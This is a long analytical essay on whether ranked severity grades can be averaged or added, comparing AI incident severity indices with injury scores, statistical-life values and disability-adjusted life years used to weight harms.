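Multiplying grades causes a further problem. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a design, engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. Suppose two failures are equally hard to detect. The first has a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 2, which multiply to 16. The second has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 5, which multiply to 20, so it gets priority. If the severity and occurrence scales ran from 11 to 20 instead, the products would be 18 × 12 = 216 and 14 × 15 = 210, and the first failure would get priority. The distances between ratings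 are the same in both versions, so a meaningful product requires scales with a true zero as well as equal spacing.

Security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose equation turns eight graded properties of a flaw into a severity score of up to 10. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, objected that the group behind CVSS had never justified the equation, formally or with evidence. They proposed using decision trees instead. An analyst answers a few qualitative questions about the flaw, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it, and arrives at an action such as "defer" without calculating anything.

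A year later, Spring co-wrote a study that partly answered the objection, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, and a voting procedure merged their judgements. The researchers then calculated the scores closest to the official ones that fully matched the merged judgements. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, so the equation reflects quite well which flaws its maintainers consider worse. But that doesn't mean a flaw with a score of 8 is as bad as two flaws with a score of 4, which an analyst would have to assume to add up the scores.

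### The case for doing the arithmetic anyway

Psychologists constantly averaged ranked grades, often with fruitful results, and Stevens conceded that outlawing the practice "would probably serve no good purpose". By Stevens's account, the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

Other statisticians rejected the whole rule. Velleman and Wilkinson retell Frederic Lord's 1953 story about a professor who sells football numbers to students. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. The professor objects that football numbers are only names, but a statistician averages them anyway and tests whether numbers that low could have come up by chance. The calculation makes sense because the freshmen were complaining about the numbers themselves. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that a scale's type depends on the question as well as the data. For example,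 at a raffle they attended, one guest used the winning ticket number, 126, to check whether she had won and then to estimate how many people were in the room.

I think this is right, and it separates two uses of severity grades.

 

An analyst can compare average grades to find out whether a new language model grades more harshly than the old one, because that question is only about the grades. But comparing the average grades of two years' incidents shows which year's incidents did more harm only if the distances between levels correspond to amounts of harm.

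Velleman and Wilkinson recommend choosing the analysis first and then checking whether the scale its conclusion requires is plausible. For the two registers, the conclusion that B is worse requires weights that rise less than tenfold per level, if they rise by a constant factor. Suppose every incident is a theft, graded by MIT FutureTech's thresholds for direct financial loss, where levels 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then plainly wrong as a measure of money lost, and weights that rise a hundredfold per level are about right.

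Even without weights, the thresholds put limits on the totals. A lost at least $109.9 million, which assumes every theft was at the bottom of its level, and at most about $11 billion. B lost between $3 million and $307 million. B could still have lost more than A, but only if nearly all of A's thefts were close to the bottom of their levels and B's level 2 thefts averaged more than $343,000. The statistician John Tukey warned that treating imperfect measurements as mere ranks throws information away. Here, the thresholds nearly settle whether A or B lost more, which the ranks alone can't do.

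Economists have had the same argument about happiness surveys, in which people choose between answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, found that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions are so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examined how much this matters in practice. One way to judge this is to work out how uneven the steps on the scale would have to be to reverse a result. Few people would believe that each step on a happiness scale is ten times the size of the one before, but steps that uneven are ordinary on a severity scale that runs from a minor injury to a million deaths. Defending a result on the grounds that only very uneven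 steps would reverse it is therefore much less convincing for incidents than for happiness.

Robyn Dawes's 1979 case for rough linear scores also gives severity totals only limited support. Dawes showed that adding up several relevant factors with equal weights often predicts an outcome about as well as carefully fitted weights do, and better than experts' unaided judgement. We can trust such a score because we can compare its predictions with what happened, but a severity total has no separate outcome to compare it with. Severity weights also belong to levels of one scale and can differ a millionfold, far more than the modest differences between factors that Dawes had in mind.

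### AI Harmonics and the return of equal spacing

Two recent indices are meant to avoid the problem by using only the order of the grades. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) introduced AIH, a score from 0 to 1 that ranks harm categories by how far their incidents lie towards the severe end. They write that the method needs only a ranking and that the size of the numbers does not matter.

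To calculate AIH for one harm category, the analyst sorts the *M* levels from mildest to most severe and draws a curve. The horizontal axis is the share of incidents up to and including level *k*, and the vertical axis is *k*/*M*. AIH is the area under the curve. If a share *f*ₖ of the incidents is at level *k*, the curve rises from (*k* − 1)/*M* to *k*/*M* over a width of *f*ₖ. The area of that strip is *f*ₖ(*k* − ½)/*M*, and adding up the strips gives

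AIH = (average rank − ½) / *M*.

AIH is the average rank, rescaled. Vei and colleagues point out that changing the top level's label from 9 to 10 does not affect AIH, but this is only because the formula replaces the labels with evenly spaced ones. Stevens had noticed that rank correlation also assumes equal intervals between successive ranks, although it looks like an ordinal statistic.

Adding a level that no incident reaches can reverse a ranking by AIH, which shows that the ranking depends on the assumed spacing between levels. Suppose category P has six incidents at level 1 and four at level 3, while category Q has ten at level 2. On a three-level scale, AIH is 0.43 for P and 0.50 for Q. If a new, unused level is added between 2 and 3, the order of the incidents stays the same, but AIH becomes 0.425 for P and 0.375 for Q, so P now ranks higher.

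When Vei and colleagues first applied AIH to 816 annotations of AIAAIC incidents, they ranked nine groups of affected people, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, instead of grading the harms. Investors ranked fourth, between businesses and workers. They had few or no incidents in almost every category, but including them doubles the distance between those two groups.

The paper's robustness checks vary the order of the groups and the amount of data but keep the steps between ranks equal, so they don't test the spacing. Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of harm categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. When they deleted up to 80% of the annotations, the highest and lowest categories stayed in place.

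They also compared AIH with the Criticality Index, a cyber-risk score, and took a strong correlation as confirmation. The Criticality Index equals (average rank − 1)/(*M* − 1) if the analyst accumulates the shares from the worst level downwards, as the paper's results imply. Both scores are linear functions of the same average, so on a given scale they must correlate perfectly, apart from rounding. The comparison is a good check of the calculation, but it isn't evidence that the underlying assumption is right.

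Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied AIH to 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Ratings in that export run from 0 to 5, so there are six levels and the rank is the rating plus one. The formula becomes

AIH = (average rating + ½) / 6.

If every incident had a rating of 1, AIH would be 1.5/6 = 0.25. Environmental harm, where almost every incident is graded negligible, has a reported AIH of 0.2499. The formula can also be inverted to get the average rating from each published score. Among direct harms, malicious content has the highest average rating, 1.65, and physical harm is well down the list at 1.14. Most incidents involve no physical harm and get a 1 for it, so the average is a poor measure of how bad the injuries and deaths were.

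### An index that ignores the order

The main proposal in the 2026 paper builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe inequality. They rank people from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The Gini index summarises how far the curve falls below the straight line of perfect equality. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities. Each possible group of people becomes a point whose coordinates are its share of the population and its share of each quantity, and the zonoid is the solid shape that encloses all the points.

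In Giudici and colleagues' version, severity levels 1 to 5 replace people, and the number of incidents at each level replaces income. The tracker grades each harm along three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred), so every level has three counts. A high index means that the incidents are concentrated at a few levels, regardless of which levels those are.

The paper's relative distance-Gini makes this easy to check. Let *a*ᵢₛ be the number of incidents at level *i* on pathway *s*, and *ā*ₛ the average count per level on that pathway. With *n* = 5 levels and *d* = 3 pathways, the index is

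*R* = (1 / 2*dn*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (*a*ᵢₛ − *a*ⱼₛ)² / *ā*ₛ² ).

Suppose all *N* incidents are at the same level on all three pathways. On each pathway, that level has a count of *N*, the other four have 0, and the average is *N*/5. The full level and an empty one therefore differ by 5 times the average on each pathway, which gives a distance of √75, or 5√3. Of the 25 ordered pairs of levels, 8 pair the full level with an empty one, and the rest have a distance of zero. The index is 8 × 5√3 / 150, or about 0.462. This is the highest it can be when the three pathways have the same distribution, but it can be higher when their distributions differ.

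Environmental harm scores 0.4612, the highest of the ten categories and almost exactly this limit, because nearly all its grades are "negligible". It would also score 0.462 if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe. Reordering the five severity levels would not change the index, so in Stevens's terms it treats them as a nominal scale, whereas AIH assumes more than their order.

| Harm category | AIH, direct harms | Implied average rating | Relative distance-Gini |
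|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

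The two rankings are almost exact opposites, except that financial harm and differential treatment are out of place. Giudici and colleagues also calculate a second index from the volume of the zonoid, and it exactly reverses the ranking by direct AIH. They attribute the difference to AIH treating each pathway separately while the zonoid indices combine all three. A simpler explanation is that most grades are 1s, so a category with fewer incidents above "negligible" has a lower average rating and its incidents are more concentrated at a single level.

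Giudici and colleagues warn that higher values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", more incidents or more people affected. The warning is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the highest-scoring categories may need more attention when planners set priorities. On these data, a planner who followed the index would start with the category in which the tracker has recorded the least harm. Giudici and colleagues also advise planners to consult AIH, but this reintroduces the average rating and its assumption that the steps between ratings are equal.

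## Weights from injury scales

Trauma doctors also have to combine ranked grades for very different injuries into one number, but they can check the result against hospital records of which patients died. Most AI incident databases have no such check. Researchers have used those deaths to test scoring rules since the 1970s, and later to calculate the weights directly.

### One score for several injuries

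The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1971, grades each injury from 1 to 6: minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and unsurvivable. Badly hurt patients usually have several injuries. To combine them, Baker, O'Neill and colleagues introduced the Injury Severity Score (ISS) in 1974. A doctor takes the highest grade in each of six body regions, keeps the three highest of those and adds their squares:

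ISS = *A*² + *B*² + *C*².

Three critical injuries give the maximum ISS of 75, and a single grade 6 injury gets 75 automatically. The ISS is still widely used, and doctors treat 16 or more as a sign of severe injury, according to *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults*.

Suppose one patient has only a critical chest injury (5), while another has a severe head injury (4) and a serious leg injury (3). Adding the squares gives both patients a score of 25, since 5² = 4² + 3². Adding the cubes would give 125 and 91, which ranks the first patient as worse, while a plain sum would give 5 and 7, which ranks the second as worse.

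Baker and colleagues chose to square the injury grades after looking at deaths among 2,128 vehicle occupants taken to eight Baltimore hospitals in 1968 and 1969. A ranked scale does not by itself justify squaring. *The injury severity score* (Dehouche, 2022) recounts that they rejected a plain sum because patients with injuries of grades 4 and 3 died at a different rate from patients with grades 5 and 2. They settled on squares as "the simplest nonlinear function". Including the third-worst injury brought the score much closer to the death rates, and including a fourth made no appreciable difference. The final score explained 49% of the variance in mortality.

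In the same data, patients with equal scores had different death rates. Grades of 4, 3 and 3 give an ISS of 34, as do grades of 5 and 3 with no third injury. In the first group 43% died, compared with 59% in the second, although the second figure also covers patients with a third injury of grade 1 or 2. A higher score can even go with a lower death rate. Patients with grades of 5, 3 and 3 score 43, and 86% of them died. Patients with grades of 5 and 4 and at most a moderate third injury score 41 to 45, and 62% of them died. Later research has found the same problem. *Injury coding in a national trauma registry* adds that blunt and penetrating injuries with identical grades also differ in mortality.

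The ISS would work even less well as a weight to add across patients. Patients in the score group that includes 25 had a death rate of 18%, and patients with a score of 50 had a death rate of 92%. Two patients with scores of 25 therefore total 50 points and about 0.36 expected deaths, while one patient with a score of 50 has the same points but 0.92 expected deaths.

Other formulas change the spacing between grades. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* describes the exponential score of 2014, which adds 3^(*A*−2), 3^(*B*−2) and 3^(*C*−2), so each grade counts three times as much as the one below. The two patients who tied at 25 then score about 27 and 12. Dehouche compared squares with cubes on the Baltimore data. Both had a correlation of 0.92 with mortality, but cubes had higher mutual information (0.71 against 0.55), which measures how much knowing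 the score reduces uncertainty about the death rate. This is weaker evidence for cubes than it seems, because mutual information depends only on which patients share a score. Cubes give each of the 55 possible combinations of grades its own score, but numbering the combinations in random order would give the same mutual information.

### Repairs and fitted weights

The ISS counts only one injury per body region, so a second severe injury in the abdomen adds nothing. Osler and colleagues introduced a simple fix in 1997, the New Injury Severity Score (NISS), which adds the squared severity scores of the three worst injuries wherever they are. *A Comprehensive Model for Trauma Research Design* gives the example of a patient with severe lacerations of both liver and kidney, a serious bleed around the brain and a moderate cut to the tongue. The patient's ISS is 16 + 9 + 4 = 29, and the NISS is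 16 + 16 + 9 = 41.

The NISS still squares grades that experts assigned. Three other models take some or all of their weights from survival data.

- ICISS uses the diagnosis codes that hospitals already record. Each code gets a survival ratio, the share of past patients with that injury who lived, and the model multiplies the ratios of a patient's injuries. If 90% of patients survive one injury and 80% survive another, a patient with both gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
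- TRISS keeps the ISS and adds the patient's age and a physiological score. It estimates the probability of survival as 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b*)), where *b* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × physiology + *b*₂ × ISS + *b*₃ × age. Researchers choose the coefficients that best match past deaths.
- The Trauma Mortality Prediction Model (TMPM) estimates a weight for each type of injury by regression on deaths.

Researchers mostly compare scores by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that always ranks the two correctly gives 1. Most of the comparisons below come from *Systematic review of predictive performance of injury severity scoring tools*. The 1,112 patients are from *Predictive performance of ISS and NISS for clinical outcomes*,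 and the 1.2 million are from *A traumatic injury mortality prediction (TRIMP) based on a comprehensive assessment*, which introduced a model with more clinical information than TRISS.

| Patients | AUC for death |
|---|---|
| 2,328 (Canada) | ISS 0.799, NISS 0.852 |
| 53,286 (UK) | ISS 0.832, NISS 0.827 |
| 1,112 | ISS 0.752, NISS 0.777 |
| 2,768 (US) | ISS 0.766, TRISS 0.895 to 0.920 |
| 276,366 (US) | ICISS 0.726 or 0.793, single worst injury 0.743 |
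| 312,592 (US) | ICISS 0.855 or 0.867, single worst injury 0.866 |
| 1,198,885 (US) | TRISS 0.923, TRIMP 0.964 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because they depend heavily on the mix of patients. In the review, the figure for the ISS alone ranges from 0.57 in a study of 1,113 patients to 0.961 in a study of 612.

The NISS is at best a small improvement on the ISS. It was slightly worse in the largest comparison, and the difference among the 1,112 patients could easily be chance (p = 0.209). TRISS improves on the ISS much more, but only by adding facts about the patient. RISC II, another fitted model, does the same. *The AdHOC (age, head injury, oxygenation, circulation) score* reports an AUC of 0.942 for RISC II and 0.815 for the ISS. The same injury is much more dangerous to some people than to others, and a weight based on the injury alone cannot reflect that.

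The two ICISS figures in each row come from different ways of calculating the survival ratios. The usual way includes every patient with the injury, so a broken finger gets a low ratio if people with broken fingers often have fatal head injuries too. Using only patients with a single injury removes this effect, and in the first American dataset it raised the AUC from 0.726 to 0.793. With ratios from all patients, ICISS did worse than a model that used only the worst injury. *IMP-ICDX* reports that TMPM predicts deaths better than both ICISS and the ISS but tends to overestimate severity. That paper proposes a successor with a weight for each diagnosis code, estimated from 794,098 patients at 738 hospitals.

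A high AUC doesn't show that scores can be meaningfully added, because the AUC depends only on their order. Squaring every ISS would leave it unchanged. Addition requires calibration, meaning that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% die. Among the 1,112 patients, predictions from both the ISS and the NISS failed a standard calibration test (p < 0.001). A well-calibrated probability of death can serve as a weight on a ratio scale, because the sum over many patients is the expected number of deaths.

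### Injuries as fractions of a death

A probability of death is a poor weight for injuries that disable people without killing them. Few people die from losing a hand, so a model fitted to deaths would give the loss almost no weight. When the US Department of Transportation compares the costs and benefits of safety rules, it values each such injury as a fraction of a death.

The U.S. Department of Transportation starts from the value of a statistical life, which is a price for small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) bases the department's value on nine studies of how much more employers pay workers in riskier jobs. The value is the same for everyone, regardless of age or income. It is currently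 $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated).

Researchers rated how much each type of injury reduces quality of life, and for how long, compared with perfect health. The department averaged the results by the patient's highest AIS grade. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) lists the fractions in current use, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

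| Highest AIS grade | Square in the ISS | Fraction of a death | Value | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1 | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2 Moderate | 4 | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| 3 Serious | 9 | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4 Severe | 16 | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5 Critical | 25 | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6 Unsurvivable | Total set to 75 | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

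One death therefore counts as much as about 333 minor injuries. This ratio is approximate because 0.003 is a rounded figure, consistent with ratios from 286 to 400. The $14.2 million cancels out, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The steps between severity levels are uneven. A moderate injury counts almost 16 times as much as a minor one, but a serious injury counts only about twice as much as a moderate one.

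The department applies one fraction per person, based on the worst injury, because the averages already include the other injuries these patients tend to have. The two patients who tied at an ISS of 25 therefore get 0.593 and 0.266, and the first counts more than twice as much as the second. The 2016 guidance also tells analysts to state the values of deaths and injuries both separately and together, because they come partly from different methods. That would be a good rule for AI incidents too, since a reader who disputes the figure of 333 could then redo the sum.

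The dollar value matters when physical harm and financial loss are added together. The lower end of MIT FutureTech's level 4 implies $1 million per death, about a fourteenth of the department's figure. The dollar value is also a policy choice that can change. In February 2026, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its guidance from two years earlier, citing weak supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted. The transport figure also rose with prices and incomes, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. An index that used each year's value would rise by 56% over that period if the number of deaths stayed the same, so an analyst comparing years should use one base year's value throughout.

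### Police grades

Most crash records contain no AIS grades because police officers complete the records at the roadside. The officers use a coarser scale called KABCO: killed (K), incapacitating injury (A), non-incapacitating injury (B), possible injury (C) and no injury (O). An AI incident database has a similar problem, since a news report may describe a pedestrian as "seriously hurt" but will rarely include a diagnosis.

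Wang (2023), in *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators*, describes how the US road safety agency converts one scale into the other. Researchers take crashes for which they have both the police grade and the medical one, and work out what share of people at each police grade fall at each AIS grade. Suppose that of 100 people with an A, 60 turn out to have minor injuries, 25 moderate, 10 serious and 5 critical. The average fraction of a death is

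0.60 × 0.003 + 0.25 × 0.047 + 0.10 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 0.593 ≈ 0.054.

The five critical injuries contribute more than half of that, so the result depends heavily on a small and uncertain group. Wang has the same worry about the real data, which contain few cases at the top grades, and recommends a revision when more years of data are available.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) publishes the resulting values in 2023 dollars: $13.2 million for K, $1,254,700 for A, $246,900 for B, $118,000 for C and $5,300 for O. An "incapacitating" injury (A) is worth about 0.095 of a death, slightly less than an injury that doctors would grade as serious. That is lower than the word suggests, but *Injury Outcomes and Costs for Work Zone Crashes* (2013) found that the vast majority of people with an A or B had only minor or moderate injuries. Even "no injury" (O) has a positive value, because officers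 miss some injuries. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives similar ratios for A, B and C, but it values a death at about 760 times "no injury", compared with about 2,500 times in the department's figures. Estimates seem to differ most for the mildest cases, which are also the most common.

Conversions of this kind go out of date. Wang stopped directly mixing in data from 1980s crashes because cars, seat-belt use and medical care have changed so much since then. Weights for AI incidents would probably go out of date faster.

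### Which AI harms have an outcome to fit

For physical injuries, an analyst can use the department's existing fractions instead of fitting new weights. A robotaxi crash that leaves one person with a serious injury and three with minor ones comes to 0.105 + 3 × 0.003 = 0.114 of a death. Ten serious injuries come to 1.05 deaths, although MIT FutureTech's scale could put them a level below a single death. Researchers have also adapted the KABCO injury scale for self-driving incidents.

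Fitting new weights requires an outcome recorded for every case, including those that end well. Hospitals that use AI tools might have such data. A hospital records which of its patients died, so if it also logged every error a diagnostic tool made, researchers could estimate how much more dangerous a missed tumour is than a false alarm. They would still have to separate the effect of the error from the effect of the illness that brought the patient in.

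Data on chatbots and suicide do not meet the condition, although death is as clear an outcome as it is in trauma data, because databases record dangerous conversations mainly when they end badly. Suppose 100,000 people have a similar conversation, ten of them die, and the database records those ten and two others. A model fitted to the database would estimate a death rate of 83%, when the real rate is 0.01%. Trauma data have a milder version of this problem. Many registries include only hospital patients with an ISS of at least 9, and the Baltimore hospitals had between 5 and 60 admissions per death.

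The existing severity grades can't simply go into such a model either. MIT FutureTech defines its levels for physical harm partly by deaths, so a regression of deaths on those levels would mostly recover the definitions. The analyst would have to grade something else, such as the injury itself or what the system did. There are also too few fatal incidents. The MIT tracker has thirteen categories with four levels above negligible in each, so the model would need 52 weights. A common rule of thumb is at least ten cases with the outcome per weight, which would mean 520 fatal incidents. CSET's annotators recorded loss of life in 8 of their 100 incidents, and at that rate the AIID's 1,800 or so incidents would include about 150 fatal ones. Incidents with several harms would also produce the broken-finger problem, because a minor privacy harm that often accompanies fatal incidents would get far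 too much weight.

Death is the wrong outcome for setting the weights of many AI harms. Almost nobody dies of a cloned-voice scam, a leaked medical file or a biased hiring tool, so weights fitted to deaths would be close to zero for all three. Scams can be measured by the money lost, when victims report it. Leaks, sexual deepfakes, discrimination and election misinformation have no single outcome that anyone records across cases. An analyst could choose a substitute, such as whether the victim went to court, but the weights would then partly reflect whether victims could afford a lawyer.

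## Weights from disability-adjusted life years

Epidemiologists who compare measles with depression have much the same problem as an analyst who compares a fatal crash with a harmful chatbot. A count of deaths gives depression almost no weight. Epidemiologists dealt with this by measuring both death and illness in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the unit first appeared in a 1993 World Bank report. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates how much health people lose to some 300 diseases and injuries, still uses it.

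### The formula

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

Years lived with disability = cases × duration in years × disability weight

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a short one. Blindness has a weight of 0.187, so ten years of blindness count as 1.87 DALYs.

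Remaining life expectancy has to come from a life table. Subtracting the person's age from life expectancy at birth gives too low a figure, because someone who has reached 70 has already survived the risks of the first 70 years. For each age, the GBD takes the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country and applies it everywhere, so that a death in a poor country doesn't count for less. This is sensible for AI incidents too, since the databases cover the whole world.

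*Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* describes two ways to count years lived with disability. The formula above assigns the whole future loss to the year of the injury. Since its 2010 edition, the GBD has instead multiplied the weight by the number of people living with a condition in a given year, so an injured person adds a little to the total for each year they live with it. The formula above is the better choice for incidents, because under the GBD's method a crash in 2026 would still be raising the figure for 2060.

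### A false alarm at a stadium

Suppose an AI system that scans crowds for guns mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and sets off an evacuation. In the crush, a 30-year-old dies and three people of about the same age suffer lasting injuries. Another 10,000 people have anxiety for two weeks. The person who died would have lived another 55 years, and each injured person will live another 50. The weights come from *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015).

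| Harm | People | Duration | Weight | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 55 years | 1 | 55.00 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 1 | 50 years | 0.296 | 14.80 |
| Moderate brain injury | 1 | 50 years | 0.231 | 11.55 |
| Leg amputated, treated | 1 | 50 years | 0.039 | 1.95 |
| Moderate anxiety | 10,000 | 14 days | 0.133 | 51.01 |
| Total | | | | 134.31 |

The anxiety accounts for almost as many DALYs as the death, and its row is by far the least certain. The published weight is for an anxiety disorder, and two weeks of anxiety after a fright usually don't qualify as one. The row falls to 11.5 DALYs with the weight for mild anxiety (0.030) and rises to 201 with the weight for severe anxiety (0.523). The GBD's weight for anxiety about a diagnosis (0.012) is arguably a closer match, and it gives 4.6 DALYs.

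The duration of the distress matters just as much. Mild anxiety for two days comes to 1.6 DALYs and severe anxiety for 90 days comes to 1,290, while the death and the injuries stay at 83.3 in both cases. The total therefore depends mainly on how many people were distressed, how badly and for how long, and news reports rarely include any of this information.

The other assumptions affect the total less. Using an earlier GBD weight for the spinal injury, 0.047, would lower it by about 12 DALYs. If the person who died had been 70, with 17 years left, the total would fall by 38 DALYs. The US transport department's value of a statistical life is the same for a death at either age, but DALYs give the younger death more than three times the weight.

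The anxiety row also assumes that two weeks in each of 10,000 lives can be added up as 384 years of anxiety. Salomon and colleagues tested a related assumption by asking some people to compare two conditions that both lasted a week, and others to compare two that both lasted for life. Across 108 conditions, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98, so the relative severity of conditions seems not to depend much on how long they last. But nobody in the survey compared a week of one condition with decades of another, as the stadium total requires.

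### Several conditions in one person

The person with the spinal injury may also become depressed. Moderate depression has a weight of 0.396, and adding it to the injury's 0.296 gives 0.692. But adding weights can rate a combination of severe conditions as worse than death, which has a weight of 1. Severe depression (0.658) and a severe brain injury (0.637), for example, add up to 1.295.

The usual rule multiplies the health that each condition leaves:

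combined weight = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)…

The spinal injury leaves 0.704 of full health and the depression leaves 0.604 of that, or 0.425, so the combined weight is 0.575. The brain injury and severe depression have a combined weight of 0.876. The combined weight stays below 1 for any number of conditions, as long as each individual weight is below 1. For mild conditions the rule gives nearly the same result as addition. Weights of 0.03 and 0.05, for example, combine to 0.0785 rather than 0.08. The trauma score ICISS multiplies survival ratios in the same way.

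The GBD uses a multiplicative calculation for autism with intellectual disability, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. But it generally lacks data on which individuals have which combinations of conditions. It therefore estimates each condition separately and then corrects the results with a simulation of people who have several, as *The epidemiology and burden of ten mental disorders* describes. In 2008, Charles King and Anne-Marie Bertino complained in *Asymmetries of Poverty* that DALYs handled people with several conditions badly, which matters where many people carry several infections at once.

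An analyst who knows what happened to each victim can apply the rule directly. The rule still assumes that depression takes the same share of remaining health from a paralysed person as from anyone else. It applies only to harms suffered by the same person, so the losses of different people are added.

### Trade-offs among health professionals

For the first version of the DALY, a panel of public health experts defined six classes of disability by what people could no longer do and assigned each class a weight. The 1996 revision used the person trade-off method. A panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, valued 22 indicator conditions and then placed the others by analogy, as *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* describes. This produced weights for 483 consequences of disease and injury.

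The panel answered two kinds of question about each indicator condition. In simplified form, for blindness, they were:

- How many blind people would have to gain a year of life for this to be worth as much as an extra year for 1,000 healthy people? An answer of *N* implies a weight of 1 − 1,000/*N*.
- How many people would you have to cure of blindness for this to be worth as much as an extra year for 1,000 healthy people? An answer of *M* implies a weight of 1,000/*M*.

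The 1996 weight for blindness was 0.600, which corresponds to answers of 2,500 people to the question about extending life and about 1,667 to the question about cures.

Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected in 1999 that the procedure forced panel members to make the two answers agree. Someone who thinks a blind person's life is as worth saving as a sighted person's will answer 1,000 to the question about extending life, which implies a weight of 0. To be consistent, that person would have to say that no number of cures is worth a year of life for 1,000 people. Most people believe both that blind people's lives are equally worth saving and that blindness is worth curing, but the method did not let panel members express both beliefs.

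*Disability Weights*, a forum post, defends the 1996 weights by reporting that nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise and that the average of their results correlated well with the original panel's. This shows that the weights were not a quirk of one panel, but it doesn't answer Arnesen and Nord's criticism, because many groups can agree on answers to a badly designed question.

### Paired comparisons with the public

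The GBD's 2010 edition surveyed the public instead of experts and replaced the trade-offs with a much easier question. An interviewer described two people with different health problems, in plain language and usually in no more than 35 words, and asked which of them was healthier. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed 13,902 people, at home in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. They surveyed another 16,328 people in 167 countries online, 93% of whom had higher education. The two groups made 379,492 comparisons in total, covering 220 health states.

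These answers give only an order for each pair, so the researchers had to get distances from somewhere. They used disagreement. If two conditions are about equally bad, people will split evenly over which is healthier, and if one is far worse, nearly everybody will agree. In the probit model they used,

probability of choosing A as healthier than B = Φ(*v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ),

where *v* is a condition's position on a scale of health and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 69% of people choose A, the two conditions are about 0.5 apart. If 84% choose A, they are about 1 apart.

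The model assumes that people disagree because conditions are close in severity, but they may also disagree because they are confused or bored. In the combined data from the 2010 and 2013 surveys, 7,810 people saw the same pair twice, as the first and fifteenth questions, and 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

The positions have no fixed zero, because adding 10 to every *v* leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In Stevens's terms, they form an interval scale. DALYs need a ratio scale that runs from full health to death, so the researchers also asked some of the online respondents to compare the benefits of health programmes covering 30 of the conditions, for example one that saves lives and one that prevents a lasting illness in more people. The answers gave rough weights for those conditions. The researchers fitted a straight line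 between the positions and ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), where *w* is the rough weight, and used the line to place all 220 conditions between 0 and 1.

This last step matters most for AI incidents because it determines how much anxiety equals a death, but it has the weakest evidence. None of the household surveys included the question about programmes. When researchers tried it in Europe for the 2013 revision, the answers suggested that many people were responding at random. The researchers therefore kept the 2010 anchor between illness and death, which came from a fairly small number of volunteers in an online survey.

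*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) instead included "full health" and "being dead" among the conditions that people compared, which removes the need for a separate anchor. But if almost everybody agrees that a person with a sprained ankle is healthier than a dead person, their answers provide little information about how far apart the two conditions are in severity.

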